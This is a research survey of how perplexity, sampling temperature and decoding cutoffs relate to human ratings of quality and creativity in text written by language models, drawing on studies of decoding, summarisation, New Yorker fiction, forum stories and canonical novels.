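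Temperature does not reliably change what a story is about. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, tested one 7-billion-parameter model at three stages of training, at temperatures from 0.2 to 1. An automatic judge compared two stories with a reference story and picked the one with the more similar narrative. When the model had been trained only to imitate example answers, the judge picked the story by the same model as the reference over one by a different model 99 per cent of the time at 0.2 and 77 per cent at 1. Temperature made little difference at the two later stages, when the model had also learned from human preferences or further rewards.

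Other studies also found limits to how much variety a higher temperature adds. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports that raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.2 slightly increased variety in names, style and tone, but hardly changed it in genre. A model trained for variety was more varied at 0.8 than the ordinary model at 1.2. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increased the number of categories among 990 ideas from 22 to 23, and at 2 the output was often too garbled to classify.

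*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes diversity, which is how much a model's answers differ from one another, from novelty, which is how far a single answer departs from the usual ones. Temperature acts on diversity, and only up to a point. A model can give many different answers that are all ordinary. *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that setting temperature and the nucleus threshold to their maximum raised creativity scores for two of four models and lowered them for the other two.

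The 99 answers GPT-4o mini wrote at high temperature may therefore have been no more creative than those it wrote at low temperature. In that case, Parupudi's test shows only a bias against less predictable wording, not a bias against creativity.

### High temperature without the tail

At a temperature of 2, a language model can write gibberish or a good story, depending on which tokens the sampler allows. *p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025) compared several rules for cutting off improbable tokens. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. The paper's own rule, p-less, keeps every token whose probability is at least the sum of the squares of all the tokens' probabilities. Llama 2 7B wrote stories for 100 prompts, and a language model compared each with a story written at a temperature of 1 with no cutoff. The table gives the percentage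 of comparisons that each method won, corrected for length.

| Cutoff | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus, 0.9 | 62.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 57.5 | 58.2 | 48.9 |
| p-less | 55.1 | 58.2 | 65.6 |

Nucleus sampling fails at high temperatures because unlikely tokens together hold so much probability that the sampler must include thousands of unsuitable ones to reach 90 per cent. Six people, three of whom wrote the paper, compared the p-less stories from temperature 2 with the ordinary ones, and the p-less stories won 58.8 per cent of the majority votes.

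Text written with p-less at a high temperature probably doesn't have high perplexity. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities after "She opened the" are 0.43, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.12. Their squares sum to 0.30, so p-less keeps only "door". The perplexity at that step is 1.67, against 2.81 for ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1. The stories that readers preferred may well have been the more predictable ones. Tan and colleagues also measured variety on a set of science questions, as the share of word sequences that did not repeat. With p-less, the share was 0.63 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.64 at 2, so temperature hardly affected it. With nucleus sampling, it reached 1.00 at 2, where almost every answer was wrong.

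Claims that a better cutoff makes high temperatures good for creative writing have not held up well. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), which introduced the min-p cutoff, reported that people rated stories written with min-p above those written with nucleus sampling in quality and diversity, at temperatures up to 3. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) found in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* that this analysis had left out a third of the ratings, those for plain temperature sampling. In their own analysis, min-p was significantly better in only one of twelve comparisons after they corrected for the number of tests.

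The min-p team then ran a second study with complete stories. Min-p beat the other samplers in some conditions at temperatures of 2 and 3, but readers gave lower scores overall in those conditions. With the looser of two cutoffs, readers rated min-p's stories lower at a temperature of 2 than at 1, for diversity as well as quality.

### When the penalty is a bias

Raising the temperature increases perplexity in two ways. The model more often chooses a less likely word that still fits, such as "window" where it would have written "door", and it more often chooses a token that doesn't fit at all. Perplexity rightly penalizes the tokens that don't fit, but it is biased because it also penalizes the less likely words that do.

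"Window" choices seem to account for most of the difference at moderate temperatures. Between 0.3 and 0.8, the average self-perplexity of Llama's responses rose from 1.19 to 1.92, but the readers saw no consistent difference. *Writer-R1* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter writing model scored higher on a writing benchmark at temperatures of 0.7 and 1 than at lower ones. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026), where models continued short stories one step at a time, story-quality scores changed by at most 0.07 points between temperatures of 0.7 and 1.5.

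Above some temperature, unsuitable tokens dominate and the higher perplexity reflects worse writing. For Llama 3.1 8B without a cutoff, that temperature lies somewhere between 0.8 and 1.5. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) reports that raising the temperature of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 1 to 1.3 added 0.77 nats per token under a separate scorer, which more than doubles perplexity. The two researchers read four pairs of stories without knowing which temperature produced which story, and judged the lower-temperature story better and more creative every time. In one of the higher-temperature stories, a map shows a river that "hasn't existed for centuries", and a character then asks how it can be missing from the map.

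The temperature at which text starts to break down depends on the model and the cutoff. Parupudi's warm setting of 1.1 lies between the temperatures that readers of Llama's text could not tell apart and the one at which Zephyr's stories broke down. Some of the 99 verdicts may therefore be right and others wrong, and only readers could tell which.

The size of the perplexity gap would not separate them either. In one of the four pairs that Nik Khah and Bahreini read, the higher-temperature story was more predictable, with an average surprisal of 1.36 against 1.71, and they still rated it lower. They also paired stories that Zephyr had written at temperature 1, choosing those that differed most in predictability. Of the four less predictable stories, two had breaks in logic and scored 1 and 2 out of 5 for coherence. The other two scored 4 and 4.5, and the researchers judged the story that scored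 4.5 both better and more creative than its more predictable partner. They found that in the three stories with the worst breaks in logic across both sets, the high surprisal was not concentrated in the sentences where the logic failed.

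## How readers' quality ratings relate to probability

The temperature studies compared text at only a few settings, so they can't show where text stops improving as it becomes more predictable. A more direct method is to collect texts that range from very improbable to very probable, ask people to rate each one, and plot the ratings against the log-probabilities the model assigns. Log-probability is the negative of total surprisal, so values nearer zero mean more probable text.

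### The likelihood trap

Zhang and colleagues plotted quality ratings against log-probability for text from GPT-2. They asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 continuations of short openings on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". The average rating rose with log-probability up to −58.09 and then fell. They call this the likelihood trap. A method that keeps searching for more probable text eventually passes the peak and produces worse text.

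To convert a total log-probability into a perplexity, we need the number of tokens. Every continuation in the paper's main study had exactly 30 tokens. If the same was true here, the average surprisal at the peak is 58.09/30, or 1.936 nats, and the perplexity is about 6.9. One of the paper's printed examples supports this assumption, because it has exactly 30 tokens if each word and punctuation mark counts as one.

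That example continues a complaint about a company's phone menu, which breaks off at "you can still get a live". Zhang and colleagues print three continuations:

| Their label | How the text continues | Log-probability | Perplexity over 30 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | "answer from a female administratoria", then strings of random letters | −229 | about 2,070 |
| Reasonable | "message or call on line", then a complaint that the company is making excuses | −86 | 17.6 |
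| Repetition | "link to a phone number here", then the opening again, word for word | −23 | 2.2 |

The repetitive text has by far the best perplexity. In a second set of examples, about the Atlanta Falcons football team, the sensible continuation has a perplexity of about 11.8, and one that copies the opening has a perplexity of 1.6. The researchers added the labels themselves as illustrations, since the crowdworkers rated only overall quality.

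The peak is well below 12.38, the perplexity that Holtzman and colleagues measured for human text under GPT-2 Large. It is close to 8, the value readers liked best in the Mirostat experiment, probably because GPT-2's surprising words are often mistakes in that experiment too.

The exact position of the peak is uncertain because the plot has only 20 points, each the average of five texts, and the raters disagreed a lot. In a later check, five people judged the same texts, and their agreement about which of two was better was only 0.196, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

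Fewer than 0.5 per cent of the texts GPT-2 wrote by plain sampling had a higher probability than the one at which readers' ratings peaked. Among the rest, more probable text was rated higher on average, so lower perplexity correctly indicated better text.

Selecting text for its probability makes it more likely to lie beyond the peak in readers' ratings. Suppose 0.5 per cent of samples lie beyond that peak and a developer keeps the most probable of several. The chance that the chosen text lies beyond the peak is about 5 per cent with 10 samples, 39 per cent with 100 and 92 per cent with 500. Beam search, or training a generator to lower its perplexity, favours probable text much more strongly.

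The risk also depends on the prompt. For some openings, nearly half of the samples had a log probability above −58.09, so a cutoff at that value would have discarded much ordinary text.

### Equal probability, unequal quality

Zhang and colleagues tried to use the curve to build a better decoding method, called selective sampling. It draws a whole text by plain sampling and rejects it if its probability is past the peak. Otherwise, the more probable the text, the more likely the method is to keep it. Raters liked its texts less than those from temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling, which suggests that log-probability is not a good guide to quality below the peak.

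Researchers paired texts that had the same length and total probability, and therefore the same perplexity. One text in each pair came from plain sampling and the other from a common decoding method. Raters clearly preferred texts sampled at a temperature of 0.7 over their plainly sampled counterparts, but the difference was less clear for the other settings.

Perplexity can't explain why readers prefer one of two texts with the same perplexity. A plausible explanation is that the surprisal is spread differently across the tokens. For example, 30 tokens with a surprisal of 1.93 nats each add up to about 58 nats, and so do 29 tokens at 1.6 nats and one at 11.6. The model gave that last token a probability of about 1 in 110,000, and a single word like that can ruin a sentence. Temperature sampling makes such a choice rare at every step, while selective sampling checks only the total surprisal.

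### Information close to the entropy

Meister and colleagues proposed that quality peaks at intermediate probability because people try to pass on information efficiently without being misunderstood. Text with too little information is dull, and text with too much is hard to follow. Their expected information hypothesis is that text seems human when its total surprisal is close to the entropy of natural text.

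To test this, Meister and colleagues trained the medium-sized GPT-2 further on story prompts and used BART, another language model, to summarise news articles. They generated text with greedy decoding, several kinds of beam search, and sampling methods. Five people rated each of more than 3,000 examples on a scale from 0 to 7. They rated stories for fluency and naturalness, and summaries for quality and accuracy. The entropy of natural text is unknown, so the researchers used the model's entropy instead, which they estimated by averaging the surprisal of 100 fresh samples for each prompt.

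In the stories, the human texts and the best-rated generated texts had surprisals clustered around the model's entropy, while the worst-rated texts had much lower surprisals. The pattern held after dividing surprisal by text length, so it wasn't only due to short texts scoring badly. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy also got significantly higher ratings than other texts.

Fewer than 5 per cent of the rated texts were less probable than this range, because most of the decoding methods favour probable text. The experiment therefore shows that readers dislike text with too little information, but it hardly tests whether they dislike text with too much. Being close to the entropy also can't be enough to make a text good, because plain samples from a model are close to its entropy on average and got the lowest ratings in the main study by Zhang and colleagues.

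The two studies' findings also seem to differ on where the best text lies. If the log-probabilities of a model's samples follow a bell curve, the most probable 0.5 per cent start about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. That puts the peak found by Zhang and colleagues far outside the range that Meister and colleagues favour. The extra training on stories may have removed some of the errors that make GPT-2's typical text bad, which would move the best point closer to the entropy. In both studies, readers rated the most probable text badly.

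### Locally typical sampling

The hypothesis concerns whole texts, but a decoding method has to choose one token at a time. In *Locally Typical Sampling*, Meister and colleagues therefore apply a stricter version to every token. Their reasoning is that a near-impossible word early in a sentence doesn't become acceptable because very predictable words follow it. At each step, the method works as follows:

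1. Calculate the entropy of the next-token distribution.
2. For each token, find the distance between its surprisal and that entropy.
3. Keep tokens in order of distance, closest first, until their probabilities add up to a threshold.
4. Sample from the tokens kept, in proportion to their probabilities.

In the "She opened the" example, a threshold of 0.2 keeps only "window", the token whose surprisal is closest to the entropy. A threshold of 0.95 keeps everything except "piano", as does nucleus sampling at 0.95. The method can still keep predictable words, because when the model is nearly certain of the next token, the entropy is close to zero and the most likely token is the closest match.

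In the story test, crowdworkers rated 200 texts from each source for fluency, coherence and interest on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows some of the results, with each text's perplexity under the model that generated the stories.

| Source | Perplexity | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k 30 | 7.07 | 4.13 |
| Mirostat | 8.14 | 4.12 |
| Nucleus 0.95 | 11.65 | 4.13 |
| Locally typical, 0.2 | 14.25 | 4.15 |
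| Human writers | 16.33 | 4.12 |
| Plain sampling | 25.67 | 4.13 |

All ten sources scored between 4.09 and 4.15, with a standard error of 0.02, although perplexity varied more than threefold. Perplexity may not matter to readers within this range, or the raters may not have been paying close attention. The paper prints a plainly sampled story containing the phrase "sadistic rec thunking of time stopping magic circle", and a careful reader would be unlikely to rate such stories as highly as human ones. The reported perplexity of 25.34 for text sampled at a temperature of 0.5 is also very unlikely to be right, because it is almost the same as for plain sampling, and a lower temperature favors more probable words.

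For news summaries, beam search output had a perplexity of 1.39 and got the highest rating, 4.35, compared with 4.31 for human summaries. A summary has far fewer acceptable versions than a story, so a very predictable one can be good. Over a wide range of thresholds, locally typical sampling repeated itself about as little as human writers did, which was its clearest advantage. Top-k and nucleus sampling needed more careful tuning to do this.

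### Did SummEval test perplexity?

Several papers support their criticism of perplexity by citing *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), a study of summaries that did not test perplexity. Parupudi cites it for the claim that perplexity "correlates poorly with human quality judgments", and Parupudi and colleagues repeat the claim for "perplexity-class metrics".

Fabbri and colleagues tested 14 metrics, most of which compare a summary with human-written ones, along with simple statistics such as length. They ranked 16 summarisation models by each metric and by three experts' ratings, then measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, agreement with the experts was 0.25 on coherence and 0.41 on relevance, but more than 0.5 on factual consistency and fluency. The study supports a general warning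 that automatic metrics often miss coherence and relevance.

In its data, models that repeated more two-word phrases tended to get lower ratings for coherence (−0.38) and relevance (−0.46), even though repetition usually improves a text's perplexity score.

*Chainpoll* (2023) later calculated perplexity on the same summaries, using an OpenAI model that could also see the source article. Perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.458 with human ratings of factual consistency, about as good as the best of the five metrics compared.

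*Chainpoll* attributes this success to the weakness of the models that wrote the summaries. Some wrote nearly incoherent text, such as a football report in which a team plays against itself, and a stronger model assigns such text a low probability. The advantage disappeared on answers from a strong model, where GPTScore, a metric based on perplexity, did little better than guessing at finding false statements. Similarly, perplexity detected Llama's broken text at a temperature of 1.5 but did not rank the readable texts by quality.

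A model's probabilities can be more useful when they measure something other than how predictable the summary is. *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models* (2021) scores a summary by how much it helps a model predict the original article. On the SummEval data, its best score agreed with expert ratings at 0.47 for coherence and 0.66 for relevance, clearly better than ROUGE-1.

SummEval also found that crowdworkers' and experts' ratings of the same summaries were almost uncorrelated, which is a reason for caution about the other studies in this section. Zhang and colleagues made their crowdworkers pass a test first, which probably helped, but their raters still agreed only weakly.

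### Preference training and newer models

Current assistants go through preference training on pairs of answers, one of which is marked as better. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), rewards the model for increasing the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, even if both probabilities fall. For example, if the better answer goes from 0.010 to 0.005 and the worse from 0.008 to 0.001, the ratio rises from 1.25 to 5, and DPO rewards the change.

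Some developers add a second training goal to keep the better answer probable. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether this helps, using models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and three preference-training methods. During training, they tracked the average log-probability each model gave to better answers it hadn't been trained on. They also had each model answer 433 prompts and compared its answers with those of other assistants, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

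The models did best when the better answers had a moderate probability. A curve fitted the results with errors about 25 per cent smaller than those of a straight line. A curve always fits at least as well as a line, so this alone doesn't prove there is a peak, but the best results on the researchers' other plots also fell in the middle.

Models that gave the better answers a lower probability wrote more varied text but did worse on factual questions. If the probability fell too far, the output got worse, sometimes because the model began producing irrelevant tokens. A developer who wants varied writing may therefore need to stop training at a different point from one who wants accurate recall.

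Unlike the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, this one used the probabilities of fixed answers. Like held-out perplexity, these measure the model rather than the text it generates. This experiment also used a reward model, trained to predict human preferences, to judge the results instead of readers.

The 2026 temperature experiment by Parupudi and colleagues is closer to the original curve, although its judges ranked creativity rather than general quality. The AI judges favoured the middle temperature, 0.8. This fits a curve that peaks in the middle, but three temperatures are too few to locate the peak.

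Llama's responses at a temperature of 0.3 had an average self-perplexity of 1.19, lower than the 1.6 of GPT-2's repetitive text about the Falcons, yet readers liked them as much as its responses at 0.8. Instruction-tuned models assign much higher probabilities to their next tokens than GPT-2 does, so a perplexity that indicates a loop in GPT-2's text can be normal for them. A target perplexity taken from one model therefore can't simply be applied to another.

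### What ratings of single texts leave out

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that answers "I don't know" to everything. The answer is reasonable and people often say it, so a rater who sees it once has no reason to mark it down. Only someone who reads many of the chatbot's answers would notice that they are all the same.

Most rating studies make it hard to notice when a generator repeats itself across texts. In the main experiment by Zhang and colleagues, raters saw five continuations of the same opening, each from a different method or setting. In both studies by Meister and colleagues, raters saw one text from each method for each prompt. A generator that used the same plot for every story would not be rated lower for it in these comparisons.

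Ratings of single texts can favour less varied generators, as perplexity does. In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues collected more than 38,000 paired ratings and found that quality tended to fall as variety rose, whichever decoding method they used. A developer who went by ratings alone would usually choose a setting with little variety.

Their solution is to score quality and variety together:

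G = Q + λH

A generator's score can be written as Q + λH, where Q is its average human rating, H is the entropy of its output, and λ sets how much variety matters. Suppose a cautious generator has a rating of 0.3 and an entropy of 40, and a more varied one has 0.1 and 50. The cautious one scores higher if λ is 0.01 (0.7 to 0.6), but the varied one scores higher if λ is 0.03 (1.6 to 1.5). The right λ depends on the task, so it can't be determined from the ratings. A translator needs one accurate answer, so λ can be close to zero, while someone who wants a hundred different stories needs a much higher value.

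## Whether creative writing has high perplexity

Some researchers treat high perplexity as a sign of surprise or creativity, because predictable text is often dull. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) include perplexity among four common measures of creativity, on the reasoning that less expected text may be more creative. They also note that other researchers use perplexity to check that generated text stays fluent. The same high score could therefore count as evidence of originality in one paper and of poor fluency in another.

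### What professional writers marked as creative

Saakyan and colleagues tested this reading on single expressions. They took 50 passages of about 400 words from fiction in *The New Yorker* and summarised each in a sentence. Two open models, OLMo (7 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (32 billion), each wrote passages in the original author's style from 25 of the summaries. Twenty-six professional writers then read the passages closely, three to a passage. They judged whether each marked expression, usually a clause or short sentence, made sense on its own, fitted the passage and was novel. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three criteria. The study collected 8,618 annotations, including those from a small follow-up on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

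This study computes perplexity by counting phrases rather than with a neural network. For each word, a search tool finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the OLMo models' training data, which contains trillions of tokens, and counts how often the word follows that run. If a run occurs 200 times and the word follows it 10 times, the word's probability is 0.05. The usual formula then converts these probabilities into a perplexity for the expression. A high value means the wording is rare in the data.

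Creative expressions tended to have higher perplexity. An increase of one standard deviation in log perplexity multiplied by 1.96 the odds that a writer judged an expression creative, but the chance remained low. The published coefficients imply that a *New Yorker* expression of average perplexity had about a 3.6 per cent chance of being judged creative. The chance was 6.8 per cent at one standard deviation above average and 12.5 per cent at two.

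In the quarter of the data with the highest perplexity, about 91 per cent of the verdicts were "not creative", and 79 per cent of the expressions received no "creative" verdicts. About a quarter of all creative expressions had below-average perplexity, and 8 per cent were in the lowest quarter.

The 91 per cent partly reflects how rare creative expressions are overall. Writers marked only 7 per cent of the annotated expressions as novel, so most verdicts would be negative under any measure. Going by the published counts, the top quarter held nearly half of the 605 creative expressions, about twice what an even spread would give. Perplexity is therefore somewhat informative about creativity, but a researcher who labelled the whole top quarter creative would be wrong about nine times in ten.

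The figure of 1.96 may also overstate the true link. Saakyan and colleagues marked about half of the expressions, choosing them by how many rare word sequences they contained. The writers could highlight others, but any unmarked expression they didn't highlight counted as not creative. Plain wording was therefore less likely to be counted as creative.

### Common words in surprising places

The creative expressions with the lowest perplexity included "Even when you're here, you're not here", which one writer praised for showing the narrator's emotional disconnection. Another was "knowing that he wouldn't", which bluntly reveals a character's thoughts. A third passage moves suddenly from an innocuous description of a date to the line "you're the ugliest woman I've ever seen".

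All three use common words in a common order. The formula also predicts each word only from earlier words in the same expression, so the insult gets the same score whether someone says it on a pleasant date or during a quarrel.

A neural scorer given the whole passage would probably assign "ugliest" a very low probability, but averaging would hide much of the surprise. If that word had a surprisal of 9 nats and the other six words 0.8 each, the average would be 1.97 nats, a perplexity of about 7, which is unremarkable for fiction.

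Some of the low scores are harder to explain. "The days of the week whisk by like panties" is an odd simile, yet its perplexity was well below average. A model that estimates probabilities from counts can produce this result. If a run of words occurs only once in its training data, the model gives the word that follows it there a probability of 1, so a phrase that someone has quoted online can look entirely predictable.

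The high-perplexity expressions include failures as well as inventions. OLMo 2 wrote "each word spoken a thread in the slow weaving of trust", and a writer objected to the mixed metaphor. Claude's "tape suspended between her fingers like a frozen gesture" did not fit its passage. People wrote failures too, and one writer called a clause from a published story a "misadventure of poor word choice".

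### Unusual wording from people and from models

Unusual wording was riskier in the open models' text than in human text. The table gives probabilities for a typical annotator and passage, calculated from the published coefficients. "High" means two standard deviations above average.

| Author | Judged creative, average perplexity | Judged creative, high perplexity | Does not fit the passage, average perplexity | Does not fit the passage, high perplexity |
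|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* writers | 3.6% | 12.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 1.9% | 7.0% | 8.1% | 11.0% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 2.0% | 7.2% | 1.3% | 3.2% |

The last two columns leave out expressions that made no sense even on their own. Human expressions fitted their passages equally well whether their wording was common or rare. The larger model's common expressions fitted at least as well as the human ones, but its rare ones failed to fit more than twice as often as its common ones.

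The sampling method may explain part of this. Saakyan and colleagues ran the OLMo models at a temperature of 1, where, as in the decoding experiments, some unusual words are errors drawn from the unreliable tail of the probability distribution. Human authors usually have a reason for choosing a rare word, and an editor has often questioned it before publication. GPT-5 and Claude showed a similar pattern, but with five passages per model the result could easily be chance. For all four models, the odds that an expression was judged creative were between 50 and 59 per cent of the odds for human expressions.

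### When the creativity is in the idea

A story can be original in its plot while its sentences are ordinary. Lu and colleagues tested whether perplexity detects creative ideas by assembling a creative and an uncreative set of texts in each of three domains:

- For creative writing, they used 150 human-written film synopses and 150 synopses by language models. In a check on 100 pairs, annotators found the human plot more creative 88 times.
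- For problem-solving, they compared unconventional uses of everyday objects with conventional solutions. One unconventional solution hides a dog's pill in a piece of bread and shakes it in a lidded cup.
- For research, they compared the introductions of 513 accepted and 513 rejected papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference. They matched the two groups on reviewers' scores for soundness and presentation, so that the remaining difference would mostly be the size of the contribution.

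| Domain | Creative set: perplexity (standard deviation) | Uncreative set: perplexity (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 7.03 (3.97) | 7.36 (4.03) |
| Problem-solving | 13.98 (4.65) | 14.11 (4.85) |
| Research ideas | 8.62 (1.62) | 8.50 (1.59) |

The creative set had slightly lower perplexity in two domains and slightly higher perplexity in the third, and all three differences are small enough to be due to chance. Each is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so the two sets overlap almost completely. If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen human synopsis would have a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen model one about 48 per cent of the time.

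Lu and colleagues do not name the model that computed perplexity, so their figures can't be compared with those from other studies. We also can't tell whether a stronger or weaker model would have separated the sets better.

The choice of texts probably matters more. The human synopses retell the plots of real films but leave out the dialogue, imagery and voice in which a screenwriter's originality might show. In one, set in a Land of Luck, a dragon manages good luck and a unicorn runs a machine that clears away specks of bad luck. In the matching model synopsis, an unlucky woman performs silly tasks for a fortune teller. The first plot is more inventive, but both synopses use the same flat summarising prose. Lu and colleagues rephrased all the solutions in the problem-solving set in a consistent style, which would remove most differences in wording that perplexity could have detected.

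They also scored accounts of the same films from three websites, which had average perplexities of 9.56, 10.09 and 10.87. The plots, and so whatever was creative about them, were identical, but the scores differed by up to 1.31, four times the gap between the human and model synopses. Wording therefore affected perplexity more than the difference in creativity between those synopses did.

### What ordinary readers thought of whole stories

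Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, used 200 complete short stories. Half came from a Reddit forum where people write stories from prompts. The other half came from five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which received different prompts from the same collection. A total of 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, such as originality, surprise, fluency and overall creativity, without knowing who had written them. The researchers computed perplexity with Llama 3 8B, a base model that had written none of the stories.

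Stories with higher perplexity received slightly lower ratings, the opposite of what we would expect if high perplexity were a sign of creativity. The strongest rank correlations were −0.23 with effectiveness (whether the story achieves its aim) and −0.21 with elaboration (richness of detail), and almost all the others were also weakly negative. A correlation of −0.23 across 200 stories is unlikely to be chance, but it accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the rankings.

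Each story had only about 2.2 ratings on average, so noise in the ratings weakens the observed correlation. If two readers' ratings of the same story correlate at 0.3, a true correlation of −0.33 with perplexity would appear as −0.23. Even at −0.33, perplexity would explain only about a tenth of the variation.

Translation may have added more noise. Readers could choose English or Italian, and 105 of the 115 were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories into Italian, while Llama presumably scored the English originals. If Gemini smoothed over a clumsy or striking phrase, readers of the translation could not react to it.

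The negative relation between perplexity and human ratings came mainly from the human-written stories, where it was strongest for fluency and effectiveness. Among the model-written stories, perplexity had no correlation stronger than 0.2 with any human rating. The difference is probably because forum stories vary in basic competence. Misspellings and muddled sentences raise perplexity and put readers off, and the five models rarely make such mistakes.

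### A judge that preferred predictable stories

Tutone and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 70B rate the stories on the same eleven qualities. The model rated one story on one quality at a time, so that its score for fluency, for example, could not influence its score for originality. The table compares some of its average ratings with the readers'.

| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: model stories | Llama: human stories | Llama: model stories |
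|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

The readers rated the model stories higher on authenticity and elaboration, but their averages for the two groups of stories were too close to tell apart on the other nine qualities. Llama rated the model stories significantly higher on all eleven. It gave every model story a perfect 5 on six qualities, including creativity and originality, so its ratings could not rank the model stories against one another on those six.

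Llama's ratings did vary on the human stories, where their rank correlation with the readers' ratings was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The readers' creativity ratings were associated mainly with their ratings of novelty, originality, surprise and value, while Llama's were associated most closely with its ratings of elaboration and showed no relation to its ratings of surprise.

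Tutone and colleagues then measured each story's perplexity under the judge, Llama 3.3 70B. Perplexity correlated negatively with all eleven of the judge's ratings, moderately for originality and novelty and weakly for surprise and creativity. The judge thus tended to rate stories as more original when they were more predictable to it. This may be partly because the judge rated model-written stories higher, and those are probably more predictable to another model. Among the model-written stories, perplexity under the smaller Llama had a very weak positive relation to the judge's scores.

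This was one judge, released in 2024, and it gave so many top marks that its scores showed few differences between texts. Newer judges may do better, but a researcher who replaced perplexity with this judge would have kept much of the preference for predictable text.

### Famous novels

Studies of published literature give the strongest support for linking perplexity with literary merit. In *Perplexing Canon*, Wu, Feldkamp Moreira and colleagues (2024) measured the perplexity of 9,089 novels published in the United States between 1880 and 2000, more than a billion words. They counted 745 as canonical because of a major prize, a place in Penguin Classics, or an author who appears in the Norton anthologies or often on university reading lists, and compared them with the other 8,344.

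The novels were too long for the language models to score in one pass, so Wu and colleagues moved a window of 1,024 tokens through each book in steps of 512 and averaged the results. They used two versions of GPT-2 and a third model of the same design that they trained from scratch on news articles. They added the third model because OpenAI has never published GPT-2's training data, which might include some of the novels. The three models' scores correlated strongly, which suggests that memorisation did not cause the result.

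Canonical novels had higher perplexity on average. *Finnegans Wake*, which Shannon named in 1948 as an extreme of unpredictable English, had the highest perplexity, and Charles Webb's *The Graduate* had the lowest.

Wu and colleagues trace much of the difference to a more varied vocabulary and a noun-heavy style, which put more information into each sentence. They liken a page of Joyce to a specialised scientific paper because both keep giving the reader something new. The comparison also shows a limit of the measure, since a high score can come from technical density as easily as from literary invention.

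The canonical label also depends on reputation, which reflects what publishers reprint and universities teach as well as what is creative. General readers may prefer other books. Bizzoni, Feldkamp and colleagues (2024) studied the same collection in *Good Books are Complex Matters*. They note that prestigious literature appears to have higher perplexity than popular literature, and that award-winning books are less readable, while more readable books seem to get higher ratings on Goodreads, a reader-review site. Readability formulas rely on sentence length and word difficulty, so they can't stand in for perplexity. Still, if high perplexity is a mark of literary quality, it seems to be quality as judged by critics and teachers.

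A line of poetry may have high perplexity simply because it contains a rare word. *HoLM* (2024) uses perplexity to score how unexpected the language of each verse of Homer is, partly because scholars suspect that other authors later added some verses, and an unexpected verse may be one of them. The scores correlated strongly with the rarity of the words and character sequences in a verse. Dividing each score by the frequency of the verse's most common word reduced this bias.

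### Why the studies disagree

The studies measured different things under the name of perplexity and compared them with different ideas of creativity.

| Study | Text scored | Source of the probabilities | Who or what decided | High perplexity went with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saakyan and colleagues | Short expressions | Phrase counts in training data | Professional writers | More creative verdicts |
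| Lu and colleagues | Synopses, solutions, introductions | Not named | Labels, partly checked by annotators | No clear difference |
| Tutone and colleagues | Short stories | Llama 3 8B | 115 volunteers | Slightly lower ratings |
| Wu and colleagues | Whole novels | Three GPT-2-type models | Anthologies, reading lists, publishers, prizes | Canonical status |

A perplexity score for a long text can miss a few creative phrases. Suppose a 500-token passage has an average surprisal of 2.5 nats, a perplexity of 12.2. A writer replaces an ordinary ten-token phrase with a fresh one whose surprisal is 5 nats per token. The phrase's perplexity rises from 12 to 148, but the passage's rises only to 12.8. In Lu and colleagues' synopses, the standard deviation of the scores was more than half the average. Differences of that size would hide the effect of a few creative phrases, so a link between creativity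 and perplexity that is visible in single expressions can disappear in whole stories. Over an entire novel, the average mainly reflects habits of style, such as vocabulary and sentence structure.

The result also depends on which model computes the perplexity. Wu and colleagues found that canonical novels stood out most clearly under the smallest of their three models, and suggest that text may be less surprising to very large models than to people. A modern model might even reverse the result, because famous novels are among the texts that websites reprint and quote most often. Human text can also be more or less predictable to a model than the model's own output, depending on the model. High perplexity is therefore not a reliable sign that a text is creative, or even that a human wrote it.

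The share of unusual wording that is intentional varies by domain. Editors remove most accidental oddities from *New Yorker* fiction, so rare wording there is usually deliberate. Forum stories contain more mistakes, and synopses leave little room for unusual wording of either kind. The same perplexity can therefore come from metaphors in one collection and typing errors in another.

The two studies also used different judges. Writers in Saakyan and colleagues' study assessed each expression for novelty and fit, while volunteers in Tutone and colleagues' study gave overall impressions of a story. A reader may admire an unexpected phrase and still prefer a story that is easier to follow.

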